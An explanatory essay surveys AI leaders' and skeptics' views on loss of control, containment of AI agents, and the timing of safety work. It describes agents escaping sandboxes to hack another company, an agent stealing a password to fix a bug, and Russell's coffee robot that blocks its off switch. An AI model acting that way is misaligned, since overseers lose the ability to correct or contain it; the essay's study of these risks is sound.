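Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, used much stronger language than Zuckerberg on 22 November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had just announced a proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. Wang wrote that models would clearly be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). He found it "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement".

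Wang found it equally hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than them in every field, according to *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026). But he called it "lazy thinking" to assume that superintelligence was inevitable and that safety was the only question left.

Meta's senior people have disagreed publicly about AI risk. LeCun, the company's former chief AI scientist, dismissed existential risk more bluntly than Zuckerberg did, while some Meta staff signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement. Wang and Zuckerberg differ mainly over what could go wrong, with Wang worried that nobody will control AI and Zuckerberg that too few people will.

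After the backlash to his post, Wang praised Zuckerberg's proposed remedy, which is for labs to use most of their computing power to serve customers instead of for recursive self-improvement. That limit would still allow heavy spending on self-improvement. Meta expected capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, most of it for AI infrastructure, and a fifth of the lower figure would be $27 billion.

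### Microsoft's engineering approach

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has treated loss of control as a problem with a practical solution since at least February 2023, when he told CBS that runaway AI would be "a real problem" and that the way to deal with it was "to make sure it never runs away". He said developers should begin with uses in which humans are unquestionably in charge. Four months later he told WIRED that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast", because it could bring abundance to eight billion people.

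On 14 September 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who now heads Microsoft AI, released a draft code of conduct for the company's own models, which Microsoft hopes will help keep AI under control. The 37-page draft is meant to guide models from 2027, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct says a model must never resist correction or shutdown and must communicate in ways that people can understand. The model must also count any breach of the code as a failure. This rule is aimed at systems that go to dangerous lengths to finish a task. For example, an agent that fixed a bug by stealing a colleague's password would have failed, even if the software then worked. Microsoft also says its AI is "not conscious" and rejects the idea that models might have rights. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft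 drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) notes that Anthropic calls itself "deeply uncertain" about the moral status of its model Claude.

Suleyman said Microsoft would take public comments for six weeks and then use the code in training. Writing down how a model should behave is easier than training it to behave that way, and Pachocki's worry that later training can weaken a model's good character applies here too. Suleyman's broader plan may help more. In Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, he describes systems that mostly specialise in particular fields and lack "high degrees of autonomy". If Microsoft keeps to that, it will give up some of what makes AI agents valuable.

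In his 10 October essay, *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) starts from the possibility that training fails. He admits that "mechanistic understanding eludes us" in today's systems, nearly the opposite of Huang's "I know how it works". "Setting aside the hard problem of alignment", he proposes that companies treat a model like a powerful employee who might make a mistake or be working under someone else's control.

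Under Nadella's principles, an AI agent handling a company's invoices could request payments, but separate software would hold the bank permissions and enforce a spending limit the agent couldn't change. Every action would leave a record the agent couldn't edit, and an authorised person could stop the agent partway through a payment run. Other models could check its work, but Nadella warns against relying on them alone, because one opaque model could end up monitoring another. He also wants developers to keep models' written reasoning visible, but concedes that nobody can yet make it consistently faithful.

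This is sensible advice, and a company can follow it before alignment is solved. It should work well against ordinary errors and criminals who hijack an agent, but it is less convincing as a defense against superintelligence. Security staff can usually contain a human insider because they are about as clever as the insider, but a superintelligence would be much cleverer than they are. The Hugging Face agents had already escaped their containment. Nadella concedes that more advanced models will need "more advanced containment technologies", but he does not say what those would be or what would happen if containment failed permanently.

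Some of Nadella's senior colleagues at Microsoft have said more about the risk than he has. Suleyman called the Hugging Face hack "a warning shot" and said it was time for the labs to coordinate to make sure they kept control. Eric Horvitz co-wrote the September paper on intelligence explosions. Nadella has praised Hassabis's proposal for regulation, but his own essay is about how a business can protect itself.

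### Elon Musk

Musk has warned about AI for longer than most of his rivals, but he is also competing to build it. In 2014 he called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat". In September 2023 he told senators the chance that AI would kill everyone was "above zero", and the next year he told a Saudi summit that the chance of AI going bad was 10–20%. He signed the pause letter in March 2023 and launched his own AI company, xAI, that July.

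It is hard to tell how much of this Musk believes. Metz writes that nobody at the dinner with Zuckerberg could quite tell whether he was sincere or posturing. xAI, which he founded, has said less about extreme risks than he has. The Future of Life Institute found no public information about them in the company's corporate communications up to November 2025, though it lists two xAI co-founders, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, as signatories of the 2023 extinction statement.

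In 2025 Musk said, "Long-term, AI's gonna be in charge, to be totally frank, not humans." Altman and Amodei describe loss of control as a disaster to prevent, whereas Musk described it as the likely result of AI becoming vastly more intelligent than people. Someone who expects that outcome whatever developers do has little reason to accept premise 4 (work done beforehand lowers the risk), except perhaps in the hope of making the AI in charge a kind one. On the day of Wang's warning, Musk promised on X that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, would use "a lot of" superintelligence in future.

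Others may expect AI to replace people and not mind. Lovely reports, citing several unnamed sources, that Google's co-founder Larry Page thinks AI could kill everyone and has privately dismissed attempts to prevent it as "speciesist". This is hearsay, but the position is coherent, because a person can believe that AI may end humanity without believing that this would be bad.

### Chinese labs

DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had said nothing publicly about extreme risks by November 2025, when the Future of Life Institute last reviewed the company. He rarely speaks in public, and Reuters reported that Beijing had told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval, so his silence could reflect disbelief, caution or an instruction. One of his researchers, Chen Deli, told a state-backed conference in 2025 that AI would free humans from work completely and "shake society to its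 core". But Chen was worried about mass unemployment, which could happen even if every AI system did what its developers intended.

Alibaba's leaders had also rarely discussed extreme risks by then. Z.ai's leaders were more open about these risks than the company was in its official communications. Its chief scientist, Tang Jie, and its chief executive, Peng Zhang, both acknowledged the need to prepare for existential risks.

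The Beijing company Moonshot acted on safety without endorsing any claim about extinction. Before releasing its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed hacking-related material from the training text and the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the files that make up the trained model, anyone can copy and modify it. The developer can't take the model back or update its safeguards, so it has to deal with dangerous abilities before release.

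This is a precaution against misuse by people, and Moonshot may also have had legal reasons for it. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without the precautions. But K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor. Moonshot had kept the model's general coding skills, and a model that can write software can also find many of the flaws in it.

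## The objection that safety work is premature

Zuckerberg remarked that people built planes first and worked on flight safety afterwards. Several prominent AI researchers have made the same objection at greater length, arguing that it is too early to work on keeping advanced AI under control. They generally accept that such AI is possible, so they dispute premise 4 (work done beforehand lowers the risk), or at least how early that work should start. The astronomer Martin Rees (2015), in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, thought the whole dispute about AI's dangers was basically about timing. He wrote that people differed over "the rate of travel, not the direction of travel".

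### What the objectors said

Andrew Ng made the best-known comparison in 2015, when he was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, an online post (UFAI is short for "unfriendly AI"), quotes a longer version. In it, Ng imagines a crowded Mars hundreds of years from now, where people are dying of pollution and somebody asks how he can not care. He answers that "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

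Ng's remarks contain four separate claims:

1. AI with general intelligence is hundreds of years away, or perhaps thousands. Ng said he didn't know which.
2. Today's research does not lead there. "I don't see any realistic path from the stuff we work on today," he said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*.
3. Work on the problem now would achieve nothing.
4. There will be time later. In the wording that Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne (2017), in *AI's Promise and Risks*, quote, Ng adds that "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out".

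The third claim does not follow from the first, because people can sometimes make useful progress on a distant problem. A distant date also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use the time to prepare. Blumenthal and colleagues also stretch the comparison by using it against an open letter that asked the United Nations to ban autonomous weapons, which can kill people without general intelligence.

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist whose former company iRobot makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, gave a fuller argument that the danger was distant. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". Machine learning had become good at sorting inputs into categories, such as pictures with and without cats, and Brooks thought people were mistaking this for progress towards a machine with intentions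 and an understanding of the world. Even the Roomba, perhaps the most independent robot in use, could not tell a person from any other obstacle.

In a later essay on why people mispredict AI, Brooks (2017) wrote that people had overestimated AI as the "shiny new thing" in the 1960s and the 1980s, and were doing so again. He said that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. He also noted that scientists had known for about thirty years how a worm's 302 neurons are wired, but a project to simulate the worm was less than half finished.

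Brooks praised Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, for pushing back against the same "hysteria". In 2016 Etzioni had asked AI researchers when they expected superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports 80 replies, a response rate of 41%. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years and 25% never. Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

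Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the BBC in June 2023 that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. His reason, according to Geo News' *What makes Meta scientist Yann LeCun so sure AI is absolutely safe?*, was that nobody had built a turbojet by then, just as nobody had yet built human-level AI. Engineers eventually made jets very reliable, and he expected the same of AI.

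### Three objections with different evidence

These researchers were making at least three objections, often in the same breath. Each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Objection | Closest to it | What would settle it | If AGI is ten years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI is too far off to worry about | Ng, Brooks, Etzioni | Forecasts of AI progress, and estimates of how long preparation takes | It fails |
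| Nobody can do useful work until they know how such AI will be built | LeCun, and Brooks in 2017 | Whether safety research on earlier systems carries over to later ones | It can still hold |
| The effort should go to present problems | Brooks in 2014 and 2019 | What the same people and money would achieve elsewhere | It is weaker but can still hold |

Amodei considers the danger from AI real and near, but he accepts much of the claim that useful safety work must wait for more advanced systems. He compared alignment research on the models of 2023 to psychology experiments on bacteria, which is close to LeCun's point about the turbojet.

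Even if advanced AI is a century away, some of the preparation, such as working out what "under control" should mean, could begin at any time.

If dangerous AI is near and research cannot help us prepare for it, the sensible response is to delay building it. LeCun avoided this conclusion partly because he thought human-level AI was many years off, and partly because he assumed people would notice the problem in time. "If you realise it's not safe you just don't build it," he said in the same interview, according to Electronic Specifier's *AI won’t destroy jobs forever, says Meta scientist*.

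### Whether advanced AI is too far off

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied to Ng by pointing out that the date of a danger is only half of what people need to know. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), argued that the right time to start also depends on how long a solution takes:

latest safe start = date of arrival − time needed to prepare

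Russell wrote that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, people would start an emergency project at once rather than wait until 2068, because "we can't say in advance how much time is needed". In a comic version in his book *Human Compatible*, an alien civilisation emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years and gets an out-of-office reply (retold in TIME's *Stuart Russell*).

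The asteroid comparison is a good answer to the bare claim that AI is decades away, but it is weaker against Ng's version. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and know roughly what deflecting it would involve. Nobody in 2015 had comparable knowledge about superintelligence. Russell's other reply uses Ng's own comparison to Mars. Nobody is trying to overpopulate Mars, whereas companies and governments already put enormous resources into making AI more capable. He thought a closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

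Russell was one of the respondents to Etzioni's survey. He had answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni counted this as evidence that Russell saw no threat. In MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe pointed out that Etzioni had asked only about dates. An earlier survey by the philosopher Nick Bostrom had asked some of the most cited AI researchers about outcomes, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic. Dafoe and Russell added that anyone who ignores dangers more than 25 years away should also ignore climate change. In his published response, Etzioni apologised for having quoted an insult to Bostrom and said they agreed that claims about risk should rest on data. He did not defend the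 25-year horizon, and wrote of the remaining disagreements that "time will tell".

A skeptic could still defend the objection if they were confident that AI is several centuries away, since that would leave time for almost any amount of preparation. Brooks came closest to this position, but his own evidence undermines such confidence. He cited an analysis of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950, which found no difference between expert and non-expert forecasts and a strong tendency to put the date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Brooks concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". That seems right, but it makes "centuries" a guess as well, and in the same article he called the time scale "a completely open question". The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) made the related point that AI scientists are experts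 in building practical systems, not in long-range forecasting.

Experts have sometimes been too pessimistic about what is possible. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting energy from atoms "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, as Dafoe and Russell recount, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell used the story against Brooks in particular, to argue that something considered "impossible" can be invented within hours.

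Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early days of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives more cases in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

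These cases are hand-picked, and Brooks could reply with a list of AI breakthroughs that experts promised and never delivered. Yudkowsky acknowledges that people also said flight was decades away when it was. He claims that not knowing how to do something feels much the same fifty years before somebody does it as two years before. If so, a researcher's sense that AGI is remote is poor evidence either way.

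Yudkowsky tested this on a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively answered. One answer was a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other was scoring 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, on which the best systems then scored 50 to 60%. Within months a new system had reached about 70%, so the prediction still held, but it looked less certain. Yudkowsky inferred that people who can't say what AI will be unable to do in two years shouldn't make confident predictions about the next ten.

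### Waiting for a signal

Many people who call safety work premature would be happy to start later, when AGI is visibly close. Yudkowsky's "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" argues that this plan will fail, citing a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10% of the time. People look at each other to see whether it is acceptable to be alarmed, while trying to look calm themselves.

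A fire alarm lets everyone know at once that they can leave without looking foolish, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. Yudkowsky argued that AGI would have no such alarm. After each advance, people could say that the task had turned out to be easier than they thought, as many did about chess after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Researchers would also still find their work difficult, because they are paid to work on the hard parts.

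He wrote that nobody had given a real account of what the alarm would be. Etzioni later tried to give one in an article about "canaries" that would warn of AGI. According to the forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni*, his canaries were AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and success at limited versions of the Turing test such as Winograd schemas. This list improves on "later" because people can check whether the events have happened, but it does not specify how much time would be left after one of them, or what work should start then. The post also expresses doubt that safety work could wait that long, since deploying driverless cars and AI doctors would already require solving limited versions of the safety problem.

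Yudkowsky's argument is strongest as a warning about the habit of postponing. When his institute was short of money, he noticed that people who planned to donate "next year" were often still planning to donate "next year" a year later. He suggested that anyone who means to work on alignment later should spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best alignment scheme they can, and then publish it, however bad it is. The exercise takes little time and tests whether someone has looked for useful work before saying there is none.

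The argument is weaker as a prediction that opinion won't move. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (2026), cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that "long" timelines have become remarkably short. Before ChatGPT, people with long timelines saw no sign of AGI arriving within 30 years and considered work on controlling it premature. Many in that camp now say 10 or 20 years, which used to count as "short". So opinion moved without any single agreed alarm. This doesn't settle how far events have answered the objection, but in 2026 few of the people forecasting AI's arrival would defend the wait of centuries that Ng and Brooks had in mind.

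### Whether useful work has to wait for the design

LeCun's turbojet comparison does not depend on a timeline of centuries, so it is harder to answer. Engineers made jet engines safe by solving particular problems in mechanical engineering and thermodynamics that nobody could have listed before there was an engine to test. LeCun thought AI's critics were imagining ways it could fail, and he told TIME, in *Yann LeCun*, that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but designing a reliable one takes "real talent and real expertise".

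Brooks made a similar complaint by imagining Isaac Newton with an iPhone. Newton could not explain it, would not know that it needed recharging, and might wonder whether it could turn lead into gold. Brooks argued that people who discuss an AGI that nobody knows how to build can likewise claim it has any power they like, and no evidence can refute them. He also doubted one proposed solution, a mathematical proof that an AI system's goals match people's. Large teams working for years could not prove that a 1,000-line program was safe from hackers, so he thought a proof for a large AI system was unlikely.

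LeCun's comparison with jets has a serious weakness. Engineers learned from crashes, and TIME's editors added a note to the interview about the harm this trial and error had caused. Each crash was terrible for the people on board, but others could study the wreckage and build a better plane. Under premise 3 (a failure could be catastrophic and irreversible), the worst AI failures would not allow this. The comparison therefore works only for someone who rejects premise 3 or expects smaller failures to teach the necessary lessons first.

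If Brooks is right that nobody knows the properties of AGI, then nobody knows that it will be easy to control either.

Russell answers that researchers can see some of the problem before they know how advanced AI will be designed. He objects to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that people give it. People can't write down everything they care about, and a machine that optimises the part they did write down may ruin the rest. Norbert Wiener described this difficulty in 1960. Russell has compared alignment to containment in nuclear fusion, which researchers treat as part of building a reactor, not something to add once it runs. Yudkowsky likewise listed technical papers from 2014 to 2017, including Amodei and colleagues' "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", as evidence that there was already work to do.

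The fact that researchers can write safety papers does not prove that the papers will help. Ord observes that there were no large language models in 2017. That year, Yudkowsky mentioned the research problem of how to make a reinforcement learner pursue outcomes in the world and not only its own reward signal. Companies have since built models that first learn to predict text and only later train for rewards, so work on pure reinforcement learners applies to only part of how today's models are trained. General ideas such as instrumental convergence and reward misspecification have remained more relevant than methods designed for a particular kind of system.

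Yudkowsky also unintentionally gives the skeptics an argument. He estimated that one computer science graduate could do in a week what the whole research community could do with neural networks about five years earlier. He meant that AGI might arrive sooner than people expect, since the tools keep improving. But if tools improve that quickly, much of the safety research that occupies a team today will later take one person a week. Pachocki's belief that alignment theory may need help from more powerful AI is a stronger form of the same idea.

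This was the strongest of the three objections when Ng and Brooks were writing. It weakens as AI improves, because researchers can now study capable systems directly. A skeptic can reply that superintelligence will be designed differently, but then has to explain why nothing learned from current systems would apply to it.

### Whether the effort belongs elsewhere

Brooks called worrying about intentionally evil AI "an immense waste of time" in 2014. In a 2019 post quoted in *AI has been delayed*, he put AGI no earlier than 2300 and said he would rather worry about the many existential threats already "lining up to bash us in the short term", including climate change. Ng also raised a nearer concern when he repeated the Mars line at a conference in March 2016, predicting that robots would take people's jobs (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*).

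The argument is sound if the effort would go to other causes instead. Money can go to almost anything, but a machine-learning researcher who gives up alignment is more likely to build better AI than to work on the climate. Russell thought the imbalance was within AI, where researchers put vast effort into capability and very little into what would happen if they succeeded. On that view, funding safety need not take money from other good causes.

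Etzioni complained that gloomy predictions leave out what AI could do to prevent medical errors and car accidents. If AI delivered these benefits, delaying it would lead to more deaths. Russell replied that disasters also keep people from getting a technology's benefits. After Chernobyl, countries turned away from nuclear power, and the world added about a tenth as much new nuclear capacity each year from 1991 to 2010 as it had just before the accident.

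The dispute over priorities is therefore about the value of one more researcher or dollar, which depends on how many people are already working on safety. Ord argues that AI safety is likely to be more neglected now than later, which makes early contributions worth more. Yudkowsky similarly argues that by the time everyone agrees the work is urgent, plenty of other people will be doing it.

### What Ord concedes

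Ord, who wants more work on existential risk, grants the skeptics a good deal in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He begins with what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what it will look like and what would help. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safe may find that AI was not the main danger, that another part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI research would have solved it anyway. For this reason, an hour of work is worth more the later it comes, other things being equal.

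Ord then gives four reasons why other things are not equal:

- **Course setting.** If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, turning it early saves more than turning it late.
- **Self-improvement.** Skills and influence pay off for longer if people acquire them sooner.
- **Growth.** An hour spent recruiting others early on might produce a hundred hours of work later.
- **Serial depth.** Some research has to happen in sequence, like the floors of a skyscraper, and adding more people at the end won't speed it up.

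He was least sure of the last, though the asteroid comparison depends on it. The business examples he knew of suggested that projects needed a head start of a couple of years at most.

In 2014, surveys of experts gave median dates of 2040 and 2050 for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI, some 25 to 35 years away. Ord thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done that year had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He thought early work on growth or direction, however, might be worth ten times as much as later work. He advised building the movement first, then accumulating flexible resources such as money and influence, and leaving most of the specialist technical research for the decades after that.

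This is a large concession, and Ng could have accepted most of it for technical research. But Ord did not conclude that people should do nothing, and he made exceptions for early technical work that would show whether the risk was credible, earn academic respect for the subject or keep a movement going. Some of that indirect work succeeded. AI governance, for example, is now a field with hundreds of practitioners, though Ord recalls not knowing what Dafoe meant by the term when they met about ten years ago.

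The same reasoning leads to a different conclusion as the date approaches, because nearsightedness has less time to spoil the work. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord's median estimate for the arrival of AI that could transform the world is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He writes that if we wait for the uncertainty to clear, only "the most knee-jerk responses" will be left. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded that July, lists "treating 'we don't know' as permission to carry on as usual" among the common mistakes. Ord still defends slow projects, such as writing a book. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he sees a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives first, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

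### An illustration of when waiting wins

To illustrate the tradeoff with invented numbers, suppose that a solution takes ten years of work and that there is a 10% chance of dangerous AI arriving within ten years. If everyone waits ten years before starting, then in that 10% of cases the AI arrives before any work has been done. Starting now would not finish the work in time in those cases either, but a partial solution may be better than none.

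If there is a 20% chance that advanced AI arrives within twenty years, people who start safety work now have a solution ready in 90% of cases, compared with 80% for people who wait.

Now suppose that a share u of the early work proves useless, rather than none of it, and that there is only enough money to do the project once. Each plan's score is the chance that the solution is ready in time multiplied by the share of the work that is useful. The middle column below uses the chances just given. The right-hand column is for a case where AI is much nearer, with a 50% chance of arriving within ten years and a 75% chance within twenty.

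| Plan | Score if AI is probably far off | Score if AI is probably near |
|---|---|---|
| Wait ten years | 80 | 25 |
| Start now, none useless | 90 | 50 |
| Start now, 10% useless | 81 | 45 |
| Start now, 25% useless | 67.5 | 37.5 |
| Start now, 50% useless | 45 | 25 |
| Start now, 90% useless | 9 | 5 |

Starting now wins when:

u < 1 − (chance of being ready if you wait ÷ chance of being ready if you start now)

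If AI is probably far off, starting now is better only when less than about 11% of the early work is wasted, so a 10% chance of early arrival is a weak argument for starting at once. If AI is probably near, the limit rises to 50%. Ord's 2014 guess that early research might lose nine-tenths of its value would favour waiting in both cases. His 2026 median estimate of 2038 for AI's arrival puts him close to the second case.

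The sum leaves out how much a given effort can achieve in each scenario, which *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* treats separately from how likely the scenario is. The sum also assumes that people can save their effort for later. They can save money, and earn interest in the meantime, but a researcher can't save working hours from 2026 to use in 2036.

If the researchers would otherwise do nothing relevant, they lose little by starting now. Suppose the work takes ten years, and half of what they do in the first decade is useless and has to be redone. They finish in year 15, while researchers who wait a decade to start finish in year 20. If AI has a 1% chance of arriving in each year of the second decade and an 80% chance of arriving later, those who start now have an 85% chance of being ready in time, compared with 80% for those who wait. Even if nine-tenths of the early work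 is useless, they finish a year ahead. Waiting is then better only if the researchers have something more useful to do in the meantime, such as recruiting the people who will do the work later or solving a problem that is already hurting someone.

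## Skeptics who doubt the danger or the priority

Many skeptics would object even if they knew that very capable AI was coming next year. Some think the danger comes from how companies build AI today, and that a better design would remove it. Others doubt that intelligence alone would give a machine much power over the world. A third group objects mainly to the attention that extinction gets, because AI systems are already hurting people.

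### LeCun's case for a different design

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. He is the only one of the three who isn't deeply concerned about AI's risks, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to start a company, AMI Labs, and thinks large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, are a dead end.

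One of his arguments is about errors. An LLM writes one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover. Then an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability:

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

By LeCun's formula, a model that errs on one token in a thousand has a 37% chance of getting a 1,000-token answer right, and almost no chance with 10,000 tokens. But models can recover from mistakes if they get feedback on them. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Claude's proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The formula would make a correct text of that length practically impossible.

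His argument about control is stronger. In a 2022 paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", he proposed a system that chooses its actions by planning:

1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. A world model, which has learned how the world works, predicts what a possible series of actions would lead to.
3. A cost module scores the predicted result. Engineers fix part of this module by hand, and the system learns the rest.
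4. The system searches for the actions with the lowest cost, takes the first one, and starts again.

Some of the fixed costs would be guardrails. A kitchen robot assigned to cut vegetables might also have a very high cost for moving a knife quickly near a person. LLM developers train a model on examples of good behaviour and hope that it behaves well in other situations, whereas LeCun's robot would have to weigh every action against its guardrails before moving. He therefore denies premise 2 (nothing guarantees that AI will do what its makers intend), at least for machines of this kind.

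Russell challenged LeCun on this in a public exchange on Facebook in 2019. He described a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It scores 1 if it succeeds, but a person will switch it off first with probability q. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected score is 1 − q. If it stops the person from reaching the switch, it scores 1. The robot will therefore interfere however small q is, even without a survival instinct or malice.

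LeCun answered that a competent designer would include safeguards and a way to add new ones after seeing unexpected bad behaviour. In the coffee example, a penalty larger than q for interfering with the switch would solve the problem, but somebody has to think of it. Adding the penalty after the robot has misbehaved works only if people can survive the first failure and the robot lets them change its objectives.

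LeCun's design makes it clearer what a system is trying to do, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will learn correctly what its rules mean. Engineers can write the rule "don't hurt people" by hand, but the robot still has to learn what a person looks like and which actions would hurt one. It could get this wrong in an unfamiliar situation, as the coin-collecting agent did.

Even if LeCun is right about his own design, other companies are building LLMs, which he considers unsuitable. Those don't alarm him either. In October 2026 he told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about incidents such as the Hugging Face hack, which he called "totally preventable". He said the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and the sandboxes (the sealed-off environments meant to contain them) were "leaky and horribly designed".

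LeCun is probably right that better security would have stopped this attack. But nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack another company. If the agents were following their instructions, then giving an AI system a task doesn't guarantee that you get what you wanted, which is premise 2. An OpenAI safety researcher quoted in the same article agreed with LeCun that the labs are weak on cybersecurity, and counted this among the main reasons that AI may do "great harm to the world".

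LeCun's position supports work on containment, security and guardrail objectives. It gives him little reason to fund attempts to align LLMs, because he expects a different kind of system to replace them. He is also building a company based on that expectation.

### Marcus fears unreliable machines

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of neural networks, doubts that AI will exterminate humanity, but he wants tougher action than most lab leaders do. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) wrote, "my p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high". His examples of dystopia include AI-generated pathogens, wars started or escalated by disinformation, and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure.

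He thinks today's machines are too unreliable, and that people are giving them too much power anyway. He wants companies to stop building, or at least deploying, what he calls "incorrigible AI", AI that people can't trust or align with human values. When he testified to the US Senate in 2023, he was optimistic that it would act. By September 2026 he had lost faith in the government and leaned towards a public boycott as a last resort, along with a deal with China.

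Marcus rejects the extinction version of premise 3 (a failure could be catastrophic and irreversible). He argues that people live in too many places and are too genetically diverse and resilient for machines to kill them all. If machines attacked, people would fight back and might take casualties, but some would survive. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) grants that AI will presumably become superintelligent eventually, but complains that nobody has convincingly explained how superintelligence and a motive would lead to everyone's death. The best attempt he knows is Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and he found its explanation weak.

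This is a good objection to confident predictions that everybody will be dead by 2030. It does little to rule out existential risk under the wider definition, which includes a permanent loss of control that people survive. An AI system could stop humans from getting in its way without killing all of them, and Marcus's survivors could live on for centuries without regaining control of their future.

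Marcus's technical remedy is also less secure than it sounds. He wants to return to deterministic AI, which always gives the same output for the same input, and points out that no search engine has ever hacked a website on its own. But search engines are safe mainly because they can do so little. A deterministic agent with the wrong goal would pursue it every time. Determinism would make failures easier to reproduce and study, but it wouldn't show that the goal was right.

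The Riemann proof did not change Marcus's mind about current methods. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but credits much of it to months of guidance from Alpöge. Alpöge and Claude also had Lean and its library, mathlib, which already contained over two million lines of formal mathematics written by people. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing comparable, so Marcus doubts that the method will carry over to them. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory, which was astonishing but led to little else.

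That argument is reasonable for medicine but less reassuring for hacking. An agent trying to break into a computer can usually tell whether it has succeeded, so it can keep trying, much as Claude could with Lean. Much programming gives the same kind of feedback. AI could therefore remain untrustworthy in a hospital and still be very good at attacking computer systems and writing the code for its successors, two of the things that worry people most.

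### Mitchell on understanding

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued alongside LeCun in a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, against the motion that AI research poses an existential threat. She had already objected to the risk argument in a 2019 New York Times article replying to Russell. She thought it incoherent to imagine a machine that is smarter than people in every way but lacks the common sense to see that people wouldn't want it to wreck the planet to achieve some goal.

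If superintelligence required such common sense, the crude stories about machines that take instructions too literally would be wrong. But a machine could understand what people want without wanting it too, as a con artist does with his victims. Pachocki's worry about models that rationalise bad behaviour is about this possibility.

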